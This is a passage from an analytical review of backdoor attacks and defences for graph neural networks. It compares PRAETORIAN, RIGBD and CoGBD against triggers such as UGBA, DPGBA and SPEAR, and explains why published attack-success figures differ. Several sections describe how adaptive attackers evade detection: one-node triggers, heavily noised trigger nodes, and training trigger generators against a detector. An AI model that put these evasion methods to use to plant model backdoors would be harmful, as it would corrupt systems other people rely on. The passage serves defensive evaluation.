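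The argument is weaker when it moves from these quantities to what PRAETORIAN can measure, because the defender does not know which nodes form a trigger. PRAETORIAN computes its external score by blanking out one node's features and measuring how much the neighbours' predictions change. Its internal score is higher the more easily the masked autoencoder predicts the node. Trigger nodes that resemble one another get a high internal score, but nodes can also act jointly without resembling one another. Two quite different feature vectors may together push a hidden unit above zero when neither could alone, and the ReLU then lets the signal through.

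*Trapping* compared the scores with the measured effects of 1,000 three-node triggers on Cora and Pubmed, testing every combination of trigger nodes. The external score had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the true individual effects, and the internal score had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the true joint effects. Both scores are informative, but the correlations are imperfect, so an effective trigger could still pass a test based on them.

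PRAETORIAN combines the scores, passes them along edges to labelled nodes, and looks for a large gap in the ranking. It acts only if at least five nodes above the gap share a label. It then trains a model without the flagged nodes while pushing its predictions for those nodes away from the target class.

Across SBA, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA on the four graphs, this lowered the average ASR from 85% to 0.55%, with a maximum of 3.7%. Clean accuracy was 0.6 points below that of a model trained on the clean graph. On unpoisoned graphs, PRAETORIAN flagged no nodes in Cora or Flickr and an average of two or three in Pubmed and OGB-arxiv. The special training is essential, since deleting the flagged nodes and retraining in the usual way left an average ASR of 66%.

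*Trapping* does not test SPEAR or any other pure feature trigger. Such a trigger involves one node, so all its influence formally counts as external. But PRAETORIAN's external score measures a node's effect on its neighbours, whereas SPEAR mainly changes the prediction for the node itself. The internal score would help even less, because it flags nodes that are unusually easy to predict, and SPEAR's nodes on OGB-arxiv are unusually hard to predict. PRAETORIAN might still catch some of these nodes, because a large enough feature change would also disturb the neighbours' predictions.

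### An attacker who knows the defence

Tests against existing attacks cannot show whether a defence works in general, because the attackers did not design their triggers to evade it. *Trapping* therefore also tests against attackers who adapt to the defence.

The best-informed attacker has a full copy of PRAETORIAN. They modify DPGBA's triggers, run the defence on each candidate, and keep those that still work best after it. On Cora, the resulting attack had an ASR of 98% without the defence and 0% with it. The initial detection missed two of the three nodes in each trigger, but it caught the third, which led the defence to the other two. The attacker could change the features and internal links but not the number of trigger nodes, so they could not test whether a one-node trigger would be harder to detect.

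A separate test used one-node triggers, which contain no other nodes to correlate with. The attacker also poisoned only nodes that already belonged to the target class, so that blanking out a trigger would change the predictions for those nodes less. The results below are for Cora with ten poisoned nodes.

| One-node attack with correct labels | ASR, no defence | ASR, PRAETORIAN | Trigger nodes found |
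|---|---|---|---|
| Based on UGBA | 92% | 7% | 84% |
| Based on DPGBA | 54% | 18% | 26% |
| Combining both disguises | 22% | 14% | 18% |

This is good evidence for the dilemma. Better-hidden triggers were less effective, even without a defence. Poisoning more nodes did not help the attacker much, because PRAETORIAN then detected a larger share of the triggers.

Large, noisy triggers beat PRAETORIAN. The attacker added random noise to each trigger node's features, with a standard deviation 30 times that of the original features, so one node's features no longer predicted another's. With enough of these nodes, the ASR on Cora stayed above 80%, in some cases with little loss of clean accuracy. The experiments used up to 100 trigger nodes for each of 160 poisoned nodes, which added 16,000 nodes to a training graph of about 2,200. Even much smaller versions should be easy to find by checking feature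 values or the number of new nodes, so this attack is a reason to combine tests.

PRAETORIAN requires five nodes with the same label, so an attacker could also try poisoning only four. *Trapping* does not test this. Four poisoned nodes may be too few for most attacks, but SPEAR kept an ASR above 89% on Pubmed with about eight.

Pan and Chen do not test CoGBD against an attacker who knows about it. One obvious attack would add CoGBD's error to the loss that trains the trigger generator, much as DPGBA trains its generator against a detector. The three-feature example suggests that an attacker could lower the homophily term without giving up much. None of these papers tests whether a trigger could lower all three terms and remain effective.

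Even SPEAR's results against older defences involve some adaptation. Ding and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the training nodes with no defence and against Prune, but 1% against outlier detection, RIGBD, GNNGuard and RobustGCN. They also changed the weight of the similarity loss from 0.1 to values between 1 and 15, depending on the defence and the graph. SPEAR's high ASRs therefore come from several differently tuned triggers and an attacker who knew which defence to expect. Pan and Chen mention no such retuning and found lower ASRs in some cases, with 62% instead of 92% against RIGBD on Cora, and 73% instead of 89% against outlier detection on OGB-arxiv.

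### Why figures differ between papers

RIGBD's record shows how far results can diverge. These are the ASRs that three teams report for the same attacks against it.

| Attack | Graph | Pan and Chen | Ding and colleagues | *Trapping* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | Cora | 10% | 0% | 58% |
| | Pubmed | 2% | 0% | 78% |
| | OGB-arxiv | 0% | 54% | 95% |
| UGBA | Cora | 13% | 29% | 93% |
| | Pubmed | 12% | 0% | 95% |
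| | OGB-arxiv | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DPGBA | Cora | 12% | 0% | 75% |
| | Pubmed | 2% | 0% | 96% |
| | OGB-arxiv | 0% | 0% | 61% |

The poison budget is one likely cause. *Trapping* poisons 10 nodes on Cora and 40 on Pubmed, a quarter as many as Pan and Chen, and argues that RIGBD fails against such small attacks. In its example, UGBA's ASR against RIGBD was 0.4% with 40 poisoned nodes and a pruning threshold of 0.5, but 92% with 10 poisoned nodes and a threshold of 0.1. Because both settings changed, the example does not isolate the effect of the budget.

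The budget cannot explain the results on OGB-arxiv, where both *Trapping* and Pan and Chen poison 565 nodes. The trigger's shape may matter there. In *Trapping*'s runs on OGB-arxiv, DPGBA learned to link all three trigger nodes directly to the target, which makes dropping edges less reliable. GTA used a single trigger node, whose features would have no weight in RIGBD's two-layer test run. But RIGBD completely stopped UGBA, which also used a single node, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

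The victim's architecture can matter even more. Ding and colleagues found that GTA, with no defence in place, had an ASR on OGB-arxiv of 75% against a GCN, 97% against GraphSAGE and 2% against GAT. The average, 58%, isn't close to any of these results. Pan and Chen found that GTA had an ASR of 91% against GAT on the same graph, so the architecture's effect depends on how the attacker tunes the trigger. Dai and colleagues' original UGBA results are averages over all three architectures, while the main tables in these newer papers use a GCN.

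The teams also apply defences and count successes differently. *Trapping* filters only during training and excludes targets that already belong to the target class. Attaching triggers to many test nodes at once, as Chen, Li and colleagues say the SPEAR paper does, can also change the attack success rate.

Finally, some published numbers are inconsistent. Ding and colleagues give SBA-Gen's ASR against outlier detection on OGB-arxiv as 12.9% in one table and 40.0% in another, which lists 12.9% for SBA-Samp instead. They give DPGBA's ASR on the same test as 92.4% in one place and 92.8% in the other. They also report SPEAR's clean accuracy against RIGBD on Cora as both 83.3% and 93.3%. The higher value must be a misprint, since their model trained on the clean graph reached only 83.5%.
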